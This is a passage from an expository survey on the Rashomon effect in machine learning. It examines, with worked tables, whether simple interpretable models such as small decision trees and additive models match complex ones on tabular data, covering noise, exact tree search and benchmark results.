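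Listing the whole Rashomon set is generally infeasible for neural networks. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) instead takes a pool of trained networks and counts those whose loss on held-out data is close to the lowest in the pool. The count includes only networks that the training procedures reached, and some of these may make the same predictions despite having different weights.

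### More noise can mean fewer good models

Greater overlap between the classes can shrink the true Rashomon set, though uniform flips cannot. In their 2022 paper, Semenova and colleagues considered two equally common classes and a single feature that follows a bell curve with the same spread in each. A model is a threshold that predicts one class below it and the other above. They conjectured that the range of good thresholds is narrowest when the two class means are about two standard deviations apart (Conjecture 9). They checked this numerically but did not prove it.

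The table below gives the range for a tolerance of one percentage point, calculated from the normal distribution.

| Distance between means (standard deviations) | Lowest possible error (%) | Width of the range of good thresholds (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40.1 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 30.9 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 15.9 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 0.85 |

When the classes are far apart, few cases lie between them, so the threshold can move a long way without causing many mistakes. When the classes nearly coincide, every threshold is poor and moving it hardly matters. Error rises with distance from the best threshold at a rate set by xφ(x), where x is half the distance between the means and φ is the bell curve. This expression is largest at x = 1, so for a small tolerance, the range of acceptable thresholds is narrowest there.

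Moving the classes from four standard deviations apart to two therefore increases noise but reduces the number of good models. More overlap adds good models only once the lowest possible error is above about 16%. Semenova and colleagues expect recidivism data to be above that level, because many random events after release add up, producing roughly bell-shaped classes that overlap heavily. Every model in the example is a single threshold, so a simple model exists at every distance, and the example shows only how noise affects the size of the Rashomon set.

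Semenova and colleagues also found large Rashomon ratios on datasets with little noise, including one of votes in the US Congress and one of possible pulsars, a kind of star. They concluded that noise alone does not determine the size of the Rashomon set. These results are consistent with Rudin's 2025 statement that problems without noise may show the effect less strongly.

### Noise or a missing feature?

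Whether an outcome counts as noise depends on which columns the dataset has. If two applicants have identical rows but different outcomes, no model that uses those columns can get both right. Nobody can tell from the table whether the outcomes differed by chance or because of something that wasn't recorded.

In the loan table with 1,024 groups and 20% noise, a simple model exists at a tolerance of six points. Suppose the lender then learns that the unusual 20% are exactly the likely defaulters who had recently found work and the likely repayers who had recently lost it. With a column for this job change, the best complex model makes no mistakes. A four-leaf tree that uses past default and the job change still has an error of 10%, which is outside the six-point tolerance. But a new column can also make a simple model good enough, as the parity column did earlier.

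*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) uses Rashomon sets to study which variables matter when a relevant one is missing from the data. Its guarantee holds only if the loss threshold is high enough to include all the models of interest, even if they fit the recorded data worse than the best model does. The threshold may have to be higher the more the missing variable matters, and how much it matters can't be determined from the recorded data alone.

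Some information does not exist yet when someone makes a prediction. Boner and colleagues point out that recidivism predictions look two or three years ahead, which leaves time for many chance events. They think it more realistic to assume that the best current methods are already close to the highest accuracy possible with these types of data. New types of data could still allow better predictions, which might need a more complex model.

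## Can one tell whether a simple model exists without finding it?

Noise in the outcomes makes a simple model more likely to be good enough, but a lender can't tell from the noise alone whether one exists for its own data. Searching for a simple model can be slow, so in 2022 Semenova and colleagues proposed a quick test to run first. The analyst fits several standard algorithms and compares their accuracy. If very different methods perform about equally well, and do as well on new rows as on the training rows, the Rashomon set may be large and a search for a simpler model may be worth the effort.

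### Comparing five algorithms

The test comes from an experiment on 38 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection, with between 3 and 784 features each. The researchers reduced each dataset to two labels, then fitted logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and a support vector machine with a curved boundary between the classes. Logistic regression and CART represented the simple class F1. The complex class F2 contained every model that any of the five methods could produce.

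Nobody can measure the Rashomon ratio of such a mixed class, so the researchers used decision trees of depth seven as a stand-in. In each round of cross-validation, they sampled 250,000 of these trees, each with 128 leaves. A tree counted as good if its training error was at most five percentage points above the lowest that any of the five algorithms achieved.

They called a ratio large if it was around 10^−37 or 10^−38 percent, and small if it was around 10^−40 percent or less. Fifteen datasets had large ratios, 16 had small ones and seven fell in between. On all 15 with large ratios, the five algorithms had training accuracies within about five points of one another, and their test accuracies were within about five points of their training accuracies.

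Results were mixed on the datasets with small ratios. The algorithms' performance differed widely on Eye State, where the task is to tell from brain waves whether a person's eyes are open. But they all did well on Banknote, which concerns forged banknotes, and on images of handwritten fours and nines. In this experiment, the algorithms performed similarly on every dataset with a large ratio, but also on some with small ratios. The test is therefore less reliable, because it infers a large ratio from similar performance. Semenova and colleagues suggest that plentiful data or good features may explain the exceptions.

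When different algorithms reach similar accuracy, that is only weak evidence that a model small enough to fit on a card exists. On the images of digits, logistic regression has 784 weights, one for each pixel. If it matches the accuracy of boosted trees, the analyst has found an accurate model of a simple type but has no evidence yet of a small one.

The algorithms may also perform similarly because none of them finds a complex model that would do better. Suppose the label is the parity of ten of the 20 features and the table has 500 rows. After tuning, all five algorithms will probably do no better than guessing, although the parity rule makes no mistakes.

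The choice of models matters too. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) ran AutoGluon and H2O, two packages that automatically fit many models, on the same 28 datasets. AutoGluon consistently had a larger share of models with an AUC close to that of its best one. The share of distinct sets of predictions was similar for the two packages, so many of AutoGluon's extra models probably made much the same predictions as others. Both packages relied heavily on large collections of trees, and agreement among those is weak evidence about a single small tree.

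### What the published ratios measure

The ratios in the 38-dataset experiment are tiny because of how the researchers sampled the trees. They chose the splits at random, but gave each leaf the label that most of its training rows had. A tree with random labels would match all 128 of those labels with a probability of only 2^−128. To correct for this, they counted each good tree in the sample as 2^−128 of a tree. The published ratio is therefore

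2^−128 × (share of sampled trees that were good).

The highest ratio any dataset could have had was 2^−128, or 2.94 × 10^−37 percent. Credit Card, which records whether customers defaulted, has exactly this value, as do Student and Survival, so every tree sampled for these three datasets was good. The smallest ratio the method could detect, from one good tree in a sample of 250,000, is about 1.2 × 10^−42 percent.

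Dividing the published ratios by 2^−128 gives the share of sampled trees that were good. The last column below shows the same calculation for a second run without regularisation (the settings that keep the five algorithms from overfitting).

| Dataset | Published ratio (%) | Good trees in sample (%) | Good trees in sample, no regularisation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Card | 2.9 × 10^−37 | 100 | none found |
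| Voting | 2.2 × 10^−37 | 75 | 35 |
| Mammographic Masses | 1.4 × 10^−37 | 47 | 22 |
| Skin Segmentation | 1.0 × 10^−38 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin | 2.5 × 10^−39 | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| Banknote | 8.9 × 10^−41 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Handwritten 4 or 9 | below 1.2 × 10^−42 | none found | none found |

These shares are easier to interpret because they measure how often a depth-seven tree with random splits comes within five points of the best algorithm. They also explain why no dataset had both a large ratio and algorithms that performed very differently. When the ratio was large, at least 3.4% of the random trees were that good. CART chooses its splits to fit the data, so it should nearly always be that good on such a dataset too.

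Class imbalance probably explains why Credit Card reached the maximum. If each leaf predicts its more common label, the whole tree can't have a higher training error than a model that always predicts the more common label. So if that constant model's training error is within five percentage points of the best algorithm's, every sampled tree is good, even if its splits are uninformative. Semenova and colleagues do not report class shares, but about 22% of the customers in the public Credit Card data defaulted. Always predicting repayment is therefore wrong about 22% of the time, which is within five points if the best algorithm's training error is at least 17%.

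The run without regularisation fits this explanation. Algorithms that can overfit freely reach a much lower training error, so the sampled trees have to meet a higher standard. In that run, none of the sampled trees for Credit Card, Student and Survival were good, whereas all of them had been good before. If imbalance is the reason, a simple model exists for Credit Card at a tolerance of five points, but it may be a tree with one leaf that approves everyone.

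The published ratios also understate how common good trees are, because a tree can be good without matching all 128 labels. The Iris dataset has only 100 rows, so at least 28 of the 128 leaves are empty. Changing the labels of those leaves doesn't affect training error, so for every tree the sampler could draw, there are at least 2^28, or 268 million, equally good trees.

Uneven leaves can make the difference far greater. Suppose 95% of the rows fall into five leaves, and the tree with majority labels is as accurate as the best algorithm. A random labeling gets those five leaves right one time in 32, and the remaining leaves can add at most five points of error, so at least 3% of all labelings are good. The sampler counts only one in 2^128.

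The published ratios therefore cannot be compared with the 0.0053% threshold from the theorem about randomly sampled simple models. The highest ratio the method could produce is about 2 × 10^34 times lower than the threshold, so every dataset would fall below it, whatever its true ratio. The earlier calculation that a random sample would need about 5 × 10^39 models relied on the published ratio being accurate, so it may greatly exaggerate how rare good models are.

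Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the correction determines the order of magnitude, and they use the ratios mainly to compare datasets. They suggest that sampling a huge number of trees would solve the problem, but it would not with the same sampler, because that sampler never draws a tree with any other labels. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites 10^−37 percent as the actual share of good trees.

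### Proving that no small tree is good enough

For small trees, an exact search can settle the question that the cheap test only guesses at. The program GOSDT, short for generalized and scalable optimal sparse decision trees, finds the tree with the lowest value of

training error + λ × number of leaves,

where λ is the penalty per leaf. It can't try every tree. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 8.4 × 10^18 ways to arrange the tests in a tree of depth four or less, even before choosing the predictions. Instead it uses branch and bound, a method that discards whole families of trees at once. Xin, Zhong and colleagues, in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022), describe the bounds that make this possible.

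In an invented example with 1,000 loan applicants, a tree's score is its error in percentage points plus one point per leaf. The best tree so far has four leaves and an error of 16%, so its score is 20. The program next considers the family of trees that first split on whether the applicant has a job and predict default for everyone who does not. That prediction is wrong for 150 applicants, which adds 15 points, and each tree has at least two leaves, which add two more. Every tree in the family therefore scores at least 17, even if it makes no other mistakes. Because 17 is below 20, the program can't discard the family yet.

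But some applicants with jobs have identical rows and different outcomes. If any tree must get at least 40 of them wrong as a result, the lowest possible score is 21, and the program can discard every tree in the family without building any of them.

The program also solves each group of applicants only once, even if several sequences of questions lead to it. It stops when no remaining family could contain a better tree than the best one found. The bounds then form an optimality certificate, a proof that no tree within the limits of the search has a lower score.

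The certificate also limits how accurate trees of other sizes can be. If the lowest score is V, every tree with H leaves satisfies

training error ≥ V − λH.

With V = 20 points and λ = 1 point, no four-leaf tree has a training error below 16%, and no eight-leaf tree has one below 12%. For 15 leaves the limit is only 5%, which may be far below what such a tree can achieve. A lower penalty gives tighter limits for larger trees, but the search usually takes longer.

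These limits apply to the training rows, but they carry over to new cases fairly well. By the same use of Hoeffding's inequality as in Theorem 5, the lowest true risk of any simple model, L₁*, and the lowest training error, L̂min, satisfy with 95% probability

L₁* ≥ L̂min − √( ln 20 / 2n ).

The last term is 3.9 points for 1,000 rows and 0.4 points for 100,000. Suppose boosted trees misclassify 10% of new applicants and the lender tolerates one more point of error, so a simple tree is good enough if its true risk is at most 11%. Suppose also that no eight-leaf tree has a training error below 12%. With 1,000 rows, the best eight-leaf tree could still have a true risk as low as 8.1%, so a good enough one may exist. With 100,000 rows, its true risk is at least 11.6%, so no eight-leaf tree is good enough.

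Overfitting doesn't weaken this argument, because it makes the best training error look too low, not too high. It does matter when the search finds an accurate tree, so the lender still has to test that tree on fresh rows.

The proof covers only trees built from the columns in the table. GOSDT works with yes-or-no features, so someone must first turn income into questions such as "above 30,000?". If a good tree requires a cut-off of 27,500, the search will miss it unless that cut-off is one of the columns. It will also miss any tree that requires an engineered feature missing from the table. The search doesn't cover scoring systems or additive models, so one of them might be good enough even if no small tree is.

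### Listing every good tree

Xin and colleagues modified GOSDT to find all the good trees instead of one. Their program, TreeFARMS, first runs GOSDT to find the lowest score, V. It then searches again and keeps every tree with a score of at most (1 + ε)V. With V = 20 and ε = 10%, it keeps trees that score up to 22. The second search discards a family of trees only if none of them can score that low, and it turns off two GOSDT shortcuts that could remove trees slightly worse than the best.

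On COMPAS, a US dataset about reoffending, the list contained about 10^12 trees within 15% of the best score, at a penalty of half a point per leaf. TreeFARMS can store large sets compactly because training error can take only about as many values as there are rows, so many trees and parts of trees share the same score. If a set still takes too much memory, users can draw trees from it at random.

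TreeFARMS compares trees only with the best tree, so a long list doesn't show that simple trees match complex models. If the best tree has an error of 20% and boosted trees 10%, the list may contain a trillion trees, none of which matches the boosted trees.

An analyst can instead use the complex model to choose the cut-off. In the lender's case, with a penalty of one point per leaf, a tree with at most eight leaves and a training error of at most 11% would score at most 19. If an exact search finds no tree that scores 19 or less, then no tree that small and that accurate exists for the training data.

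Heile and colleagues developed PRAXIS, a much faster program that lists nearly all good trees. For each possible split, it uses a quick rule of thumb to complete the tree on both sides, and discards the split if the result scores too badly. PRAXIS can miss good trees because a discarded split might have scored well enough if the tree had been completed in a better way. Every tree it lists meets the cut-off, but an empty list does not prove that no such tree exists.

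On 22 datasets for which exact programs could list all the good trees, PRAXIS found at least 98% of them on average. On every dataset where both PRAXIS and an exact solver finished, their best trees had exactly the same score.

Heile and colleagues compared running times for trees up to depth five, with a penalty of two points per leaf and a cut-off 3% above the best score. SORTeD is a newer exact program that, like TreeFARMS, lists every good tree. "Did not finish" means a program exceeded 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory.

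| Dataset | Rows | Yes-or-no features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 9 minutes | 11 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | did not finish | 18 hours | 26 seconds |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | did not finish | 34 hours | 35 seconds |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | did not finish | did not finish | 40 minutes |

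The high penalty favours very small trees, which makes the search easier. With a penalty of half a point on a dataset of news articles, PRAXIS found the best tree in under three minutes. An exact solver took more than 20 hours, and GOSDT ran out of memory.

At these speeds, a lender who wants a small tree has little need to test first whether searching is worthwhile. Fitting and tuning five standard algorithms could take longer than running PRAXIS, which also produces the trees. Proving that no good tree exists can still take many hours, because it requires an exact program.

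Researchers have extended these methods to a few other types of simple model, including rule lists and sets of rules. Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026), in *Falling Trees*, list near-optimal falling trees, in which the leaves along each path run from higher risk to lower risk. A doctor who uses such a tree can identify the highest-risk patients after a few questions. The restriction also speeds up the search, because the program can discard a split as soon as it creates a group with a higher share of positive cases than the last leaf above it. But the restriction rules out many trees, so an ordinary tree might be good enough even if no falling tree is.

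### Why the search is hard

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy use the term "optimisation error" for the gap between the training error that a search reaches and the lowest possible training error. This gap has nothing to do with the number of rows or with which models exist. For example, CART may return a tree with 15% error when another tree of the same size has 12%. Eliminating the gap can take an enormous amount of computation.

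Finding the best small tree is NP-hard. This means that a method that could always do it in time polynomial in the size of the problem could be adapted to solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. For trees of a fixed depth, trying every possibility takes polynomial time in the number of features, but the exponent roughly doubles with each extra level.

Finding out whether a good small tree exists isn't fundamentally easier than finding one, because a fast and always correct test for existence would also provide a fast search. Suppose a program could determine, for any table, whether some tree with at most s leaves makes at most m mistakes. To build such a tree, an analyst would divide the table in two using each feature separately, and run the program on both parts for every way of sharing the leaves and mistakes between them. If the answer is yes for both parts, that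 feature can be the first split, and she can repeat the process in each part. With 20 features, eight leaves and 100 permitted mistakes, she would need fewer than 200,000 answers.

Sometimes a large model is easy to find but a small one that makes the same predictions is not. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example from a textbook, in which the label follows a formula with three alternatives. For instance, a lender might refuse applicants who have a past default and no job, *or* are under 21 and have a short credit history, *or* have missed three payments and have no savings. The formula is short, but no polynomial-time method can always find an accurate formula of this form from examples, unless many problems that seem hard turn out to be easy.

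A longer version of the same rule is easy to learn. In ordinary logic,

(a and b) or (c and d) = (a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d).

In the same way, any formula with three alternatives can be rewritten as a list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "u or v or w". With 20 features and their opposites, there are 40³ = 64,000 such conditions, counting different orders separately. A learner can start with all of them and cross out every condition that is false for some refused applicant. It never crosses out a condition that belongs to the true rule, so the remaining list fits every training row.

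The method is fast, but its result may contain thousands of conditions. The standard guarantees also require more data, with the number of rows growing as the cube of the number of features instead of in direct proportion. The method needs labels without noise, since a single mistaken refusal could remove a condition that belongs to the true rule. A simple model exists in this example by construction, so the success of a large model and the failure of a search for a small one would not be evidence that no simple model exists.

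Approximate answers can also be hard to get. In *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Decision Tree Learning and Testing* (2022), Caleb Koch, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan studied algorithms that have a full description of the rule to be approximated and can draw cases from the population. They showed that, under a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take, no such algorithm can always build a small, accurate tree in polynomial time, or even decide whether one exists. In 2024 they showed that building a small tree remains hard even if it only needs to do slightly better than guessing.

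All these results concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast on every possible table, but a bank's table may be much easier, as the running times of PRAXIS suggest.

### Predicting the result of a search

One can sometimes predict how well a particular method would do without running it in full. Ewald, Binder and colleagues do this in *CASHomon Sets* (2026) for several types of model at once, each with many possible settings. Their program fits a few models and uses the results to predict the loss of settings it hasn't tried, with a margin of error for each. If the whole margin lies on one side of the cut-off for a good loss, the program classifies the setting as good or bad without fitting that model. Otherwise, it fits whichever model would reduce the remaining uncertainty most. On nine datasets, the program did at least as well as the alternatives they tested.

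An analyst could learn from this that CART would probably do well at a depth of four. But this covers only models the chosen training methods would produce, so it could miss an excellent small tree that CART would never build.

Another way to save effort is to use fewer labels, which helps when, for example, a doctor has to review each case to label it. Guy Blanc, Neha Gupta, Jane Lange and Li-Yang Tan proved in 2020 that for some problems, an analyst can estimate the error of a tree built from the top down, as in CART, using exponentially fewer labels than building the tree would take. Their proof requires the true rule to be monotone, meaning that switching a feature from no to yes can never change the label from yes to no. The proof therefore doesn't cover parity, because each extra "yes" reverses the label.

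A low error estimate is good evidence that an accurate tree exists, though it may be too large to read. A high estimate shows only that this way of building trees would do badly, and an exact search might still find a better one.

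## How often do simple models match complex ones on tabular data?

An exact search determines whether one kind of small model is good enough for one table. To estimate how often simple models are good enough, researchers run simple and complex methods on many tables and compare their scores on held-out rows.

Robert Holte's 1993 paper, *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, is a famous early comparison. It tested rules that each used a single feature, such as "predict default if there is a past default". On most of the 16 datasets, the best such rule was only a few percentage points less accurate than a full decision tree. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites Holte for the view that very simple models do surprisingly well on tabular data. But Holte's complex model was a single tree, which many researchers would now consider simple.

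In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), the statistician David Hand measured how much of the achievable improvement a simple model captures. Suppose always predicting the more common label gives 40% error, a linear model 22% and the best known model 20%. The linear model then captures 18 of the 20 achievable percentage points, or 90%. Hand argued that the remaining gain is often too small to survive in practice, because populations change and labels are partly arbitrary.

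Özgür Şimşek's *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (2013) helps to explain why even simpler rules often agree with linear ones. The task is to pick the better of two options, such as two apartments. Let dᵢ be the first apartment's value on feature i minus the second's, and let the weights satisfy w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₖ > 0. With Sᵢ = d₁ + … + dᵢ, the difference between their linear scores is

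w₁d₁ + … + wₖdₖ = (w₁ − w₂)S₁ + (w₂ − w₃)S₂ + … + wₖSₖ.

If no running total Sᵢ is negative, the first apartment scores at least as high whatever the exact weights. For example, suppose a lift matters at least as much as a balcony, and a balcony at least as much as parking. An apartment with a lift and parking then never scores below one with only a balcony, because the running totals are 1, 0 and 1.

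In another case, each weight exceeds the sum of all later ones, as with 4, 2 and 1. For yes-or-no features, the first feature on which the options differ then determines which one the linear rule picks. Şimşek found that such patterns were common in 51 real datasets, and that simple rules could match the linear rule's accuracy and occasionally exceed it. But if the linear rule is far less accurate than the best complex model, a simple rule that only matches it will be too.

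### Gaps on 30 tables

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. Each had to have, among other things, a real prediction task, between 500 and 250,000 training rows, and data that could appropriately be split at random into training and test rows. The study ran 16 kinds of model on them, including boosted trees, neural networks and three tabular foundation models. Foundation models are large pretrained networks, like TabPFN-3, that take a new training table as input and predict new rows directly.

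Two of the 16 models could count as simple. One is linear regression, or logistic regression when the label is a category. The other is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that builds a curve for each feature from many small trees and can add scores for pairs of features. For most models, the researchers tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives. The EBM's developers supplied its range of settings, so the comparison largely avoids the careless tuning that Rudin criticized.

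Erickson and colleagues published each model's score on every dataset. The table below uses their scores for the 30 datasets with yes-or-no labels, measured in AUC, where one point is 0.01. Each gap is the difference between the simple model's score and the best score among all 16 models, with every model at its best setting.

| Gap to the best model (AUC points) | EBM, number of datasets | Logistic regression, number of datasets |
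|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 12 | 3 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 8 | 3 |
| 1.1 to 2.0 | 7 | 8 |
| 2.1 to 5.0 | 3 | 10 |
| More than 5.0 | 0 | 6 |

The EBM is within one point of the best model on 20 of the 30 datasets, and logistic regression on six. At least one of the two is that close on 21 datasets. The median gap to the best model is about 0.75 points for the EBM and 2.2 for logistic regression, and the largest gaps are 4.5 and 11.7 points, respectively.

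These gaps are slightly uncertain. On a table of 748 blood donors, a model's AUC typically varied by about three points between test splits. The top score among 16 models is also partly luck, which makes the gaps look a little too large. Choosing the EBM's best setting afterwards makes them look smaller, and with default settings the EBM is within one point of the top score on 17 datasets. The scores also come from averaging several fitted copies of each model, so a single EBM might do slightly worse.

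Logistic regression does much better by Hand's measure, which is the share of the achievable improvement over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) that a model captures. On the same results, logistic regression captures at least 90% of that improvement on 20 of the 30 datasets, and the EBM does so on 27. Hand's finding therefore still holds for most of these datasets, although logistic regression rarely comes within one point of the best model.

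*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) also found that additive models can compete. It compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on 20 tabular datasets, using 68,500 runs to tune and test them. The study extends *GAM(e) changer or not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022), which compared five additive models with six traditional methods. Kruschel and colleagues concluded that there is no *strict* trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data. Ties on a few datasets are enough to justify that conclusion, even if additive models do much worse on others.

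### Where simple models lose

The next table gives the AUC on seven of the 30 datasets.

| Dataset | Rows | Logistic regression | EBM | Best boosted trees | Best of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donors | 748 | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.756 |
| Online shoppers | 12,330 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.936 | 0.937 |
| Bank customers who leave | 10,000 | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.870 | 0.874 |
| Bankruptcy of Polish firms | 5,910 | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.961 | 0.981 |
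| Software defects | 10,885 | 0.724 | 0.736 | 0.753 | 0.776 |
| Employee access at Amazon | 32,769 | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| Coupons for drivers | 12,684 | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.852 |

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) attributes the losses of additive models to datasets dominated by high-order interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on several others. The coupon table, from a 2017 study of rule sets that Rudin co-wrote, may be such a dataset because it mixes coupons for bars, restaurants and other places. How often a driver goes to bars should matter for a bar coupon but hardly at all for a takeaway coupon, and the effect may also depend on the time of day and who is in the car.

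Interactions may not explain every loss. All the features in the Amazon data are categorical, and logistic regression does better there than the more flexible EBM. This suggests part of the difficulty is how each method handles categorical features with many values. On the software defect data, the best-performing methods include some that compare a new case with similar training rows. Those methods may gain from remembering individual cases, as in Feldman's theory of memorisation, but TabArena does not test this explanation.

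Simple models do much worse when the label is a number, such as a house price. TabArena scores these tasks by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared mistake. The EBM comes within 5% of the lowest error on only four of 13 such datasets, and linear regression does so on none. The median gap above the lowest error is 14% for the EBM and 63% for linear regression. In predicting the noise from an aircraft wing section, the EBM's error is 1.8 times the lowest and linear regression's is 4.4 times. But the EBM predicts health-insurance costs better than every other model.

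Several of these 13 labels are physical measurements, such as the strength of concrete or the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. These measurements are probably less random than whether a customer leaves a bank, which would fit Rudin's argument that simple models do best on noisy outcomes.

Across the 30 yes-or-no datasets, simple models seem to come closer to the best model on noisy data in relative terms, but not in absolute terms. On 12 of the datasets the best AUC is below 0.81, which is a rough sign of noise. The EBM is within one point of the best model on eight of those 12 and on 12 of the other 18, or two-thirds of each group. Its gap is at most 10% of the best model's shortfall from a perfect AUC on 11 of the 12 and on nine of the 18.

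### Ratings and ranks

TabArena's leaderboard contains none of these gaps. It uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means that one model should beat the other on about ten datasets out of 11. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the official ratings of 10 June 2026 for the best version of each model:

| Model | Elo rating | Expected share of datasets on which TabPFN-3 wins (%) |
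|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | 1673 | – |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1433 | 80 |
| EBM | 1272 | 91 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 962 | 98 |

The last column is derived from the ratings, so it measures how often TabPFN-3 wins but not by how much. Losing to another model by 0.1 points on the blood donors dataset lowers logistic regression's rating as much as losing to the same model by 11.7 points on the coupons dataset. An average rank also ignores the size of a loss. A lender who can tolerate a one-point gap could find the EBM good enough on most datasets even though it loses nearly every comparison.

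The overall rating also combines three kinds of task, each scored with a different measure. *Position* (2026), a paper about claims that a new model is the best available, therefore analyses TabArena's yes-or-no, multi-category and numerical tasks separately. The EBM's losses are small on yes-or-no tasks and large on numerical ones, which the overall rating does not show.

### When a better complex model appears

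When the EBM comes within the tolerance of the best known model on enough new rows, this shows that a good simple model exists for the dataset. Its 4.5-point loss on coupons doesn't prove that none exists there, because another additive model, a rule list or a scoring system might do better.

A simple model that ties with one complex model can still lose to a better one. On TabArena, when the only complex models compared are boosted trees, the EBM is within one point on 26 of the 30 datasets. Adding the neural networks and foundation models reduces that to 20.

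On the Polish bankruptcy data, for example, the EBM's AUC of 0.964 is slightly better than that of any boosted-tree model, and an analyst who compared only those models would have found no loss in performance from using the simple one. But TabPFNv2, an earlier version of TabPFN-3, reached 0.981, so the EBM is no longer within one point of the best known model. On four of the six datasets where the tie disappears, only foundation models are more than a point ahead.

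More ties may disappear as these models improve. TabPFNv2 could handle only about 10,000 training rows, so Erickson and colleagues ran it on 20 of the 30 datasets. The EBM is within one point on 12 of those 20 and on eight of the ten where TabPFNv2 did not run. Mindful Modeler's *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* lists a limit of about 500,000 rows for TabICL, another such model, so these models can now be used on much larger tables. By June 2026, the four highest-rated single models on TabArena were all foundation models, but their ratings are not enough to work out how many of the EBM's 20 ties remain.

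A better complex model raises the accuracy that a simple model must reach, but it doesn't prove that no simple model can reach it. The count of 20 could therefore fall as complex models improve, or rise as people find better simple ones.

### Accuracy, ranking and probabilities

AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases, while accuracy can make models look closer together when one label is rare. Of the 5,910 Polish firms, 410 went bankrupt, so always predicting survival is 93.1% accurate. No model can beat that by more than 6.9 points, but the constant prediction has an AUC of 0.5, compared with 0.981 for the best model. If we accept any model within seven points of the best model's accuracy, we would accept one that ignores every feature and is useless for deciding which firms to examine.

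A model can also rank cases well and still give bad probabilities. Log-loss, the measure TabArena uses for labels with more than two categories, averages −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true label. Suppose 80% of the applicants in a group repay. A model that gives each of them an 80% probability of repaying has a log-loss of 0.50, and one that gives them 99% has a log-loss of 0.93. Both models predict repayment for everyone in the group, so their accuracy is the same.

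On TabArena's eight multi-category datasets, the EBM's log-loss is within 5% of the lowest on two, and logistic regression's is within 5% on none. These are different datasets from the 30 above, so the poorer results could come from the tasks as well as the measure. In Perlich and colleagues' census data, though, changing only the measure could change whether trees or logistic regression did better.

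The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between complex systems. Woźnica and colleagues compared AutoGluon and H2O on 28 datasets. AutoGluon had higher accuracy on 24 of them, but H2O had higher recall (the share of positive cases a model correctly identifies) on 25. The two systems' average AUCs were almost equal, at 0.856 and 0.852. Much of the difference in accuracy and recall probably comes from the cut-off above which each system predicts "yes". A simple model that seems worse on either measure may only need a different cut-off.

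As with Breiman's ten datasets, a relative tolerance selects different datasets from an absolute one. If the EBM's shortfall from a perfect AUC may be at most 10% larger than the best model's, the EBM still qualifies on 20 of the 30 datasets, but only 16 of those also qualify under the absolute tolerance. One dataset that drops out is on airline passenger satisfaction. The EBM's AUC there is 0.986 and the best is 0.995, a difference of only 0.009, but the EBM's shortfall of 0.014 is nearly three times the best model's 0.005.

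### An additive model is not a small tree

Much of the favorable evidence for simple models depends on counting an EBM as simple. Each of its curves is easy to read, but there is at least one for every feature the model uses. On Bioresponse, a table about molecules with nearly 1,800 columns, the EBM is barely within the one-point tolerance, and it has too many curves for anyone to check or fit on a card.

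Only three of the 30 datasets have both a simple model within one point of the best and at most nine features, the upper end of what Rudin thinks people can handle at once. They cover blood donors, diabetes and visits to a fitness club. Models restricted to a few features might also do well on datasets with more features, but TabArena includes neither these models nor single decision trees.

Comparisons that include single trees are less favourable to simple models. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven datasets for logistic regression, single trees, random forests, the boosted-tree program XGBoost and a neural network. It uses macro F1, a score that balances false alarms against missed cases and gives each category equal weight. On every dataset, the better of logistic regression and a single tree scores 1.5 to 19 points below the best complex model.

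The paper's own model, also called XNNTab, is a neural network with an extra component meant to make its internal features readable. The researchers class it as fully interpretable, though that doesn't settle whether a person could follow its calculation. It comes within one point of the best complex model on three of the seven datasets, and is slightly ahead on one of them. Counting it as simple therefore raises the number of datasets where a simple model comes that close from none to three.

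Better search improves small trees, but only modestly on average. In *Optimal Classification Trees* (2017), Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn compared CART with trees optimised as a whole on 53 datasets from the UCI repository. The optimised trees were more accurate by about one to two percentage points on average. Gains of that size would not close the largest gaps in Breiman's table, where single trees trailed forests by 8 to 11 points. However, individual datasets can differ a lot from the average, and no one has shown how many have a ten-leaf tree that matches the best current models.

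The best simple model also varies by dataset. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 137 datasets with numerical labels and 79 with yes-or-no labels. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, generally did best on numerical labels. On yes-or-no labels, the methods had no stable ranking, and the researchers could not reliably predict the winner from a dataset's properties. An analyst therefore has to try several kinds of simple model before concluding that simplicity reduces accuracy. The benchmark included no complex models, so it can't show how often the best simple model would match a complex one.

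### Choosing the datasets

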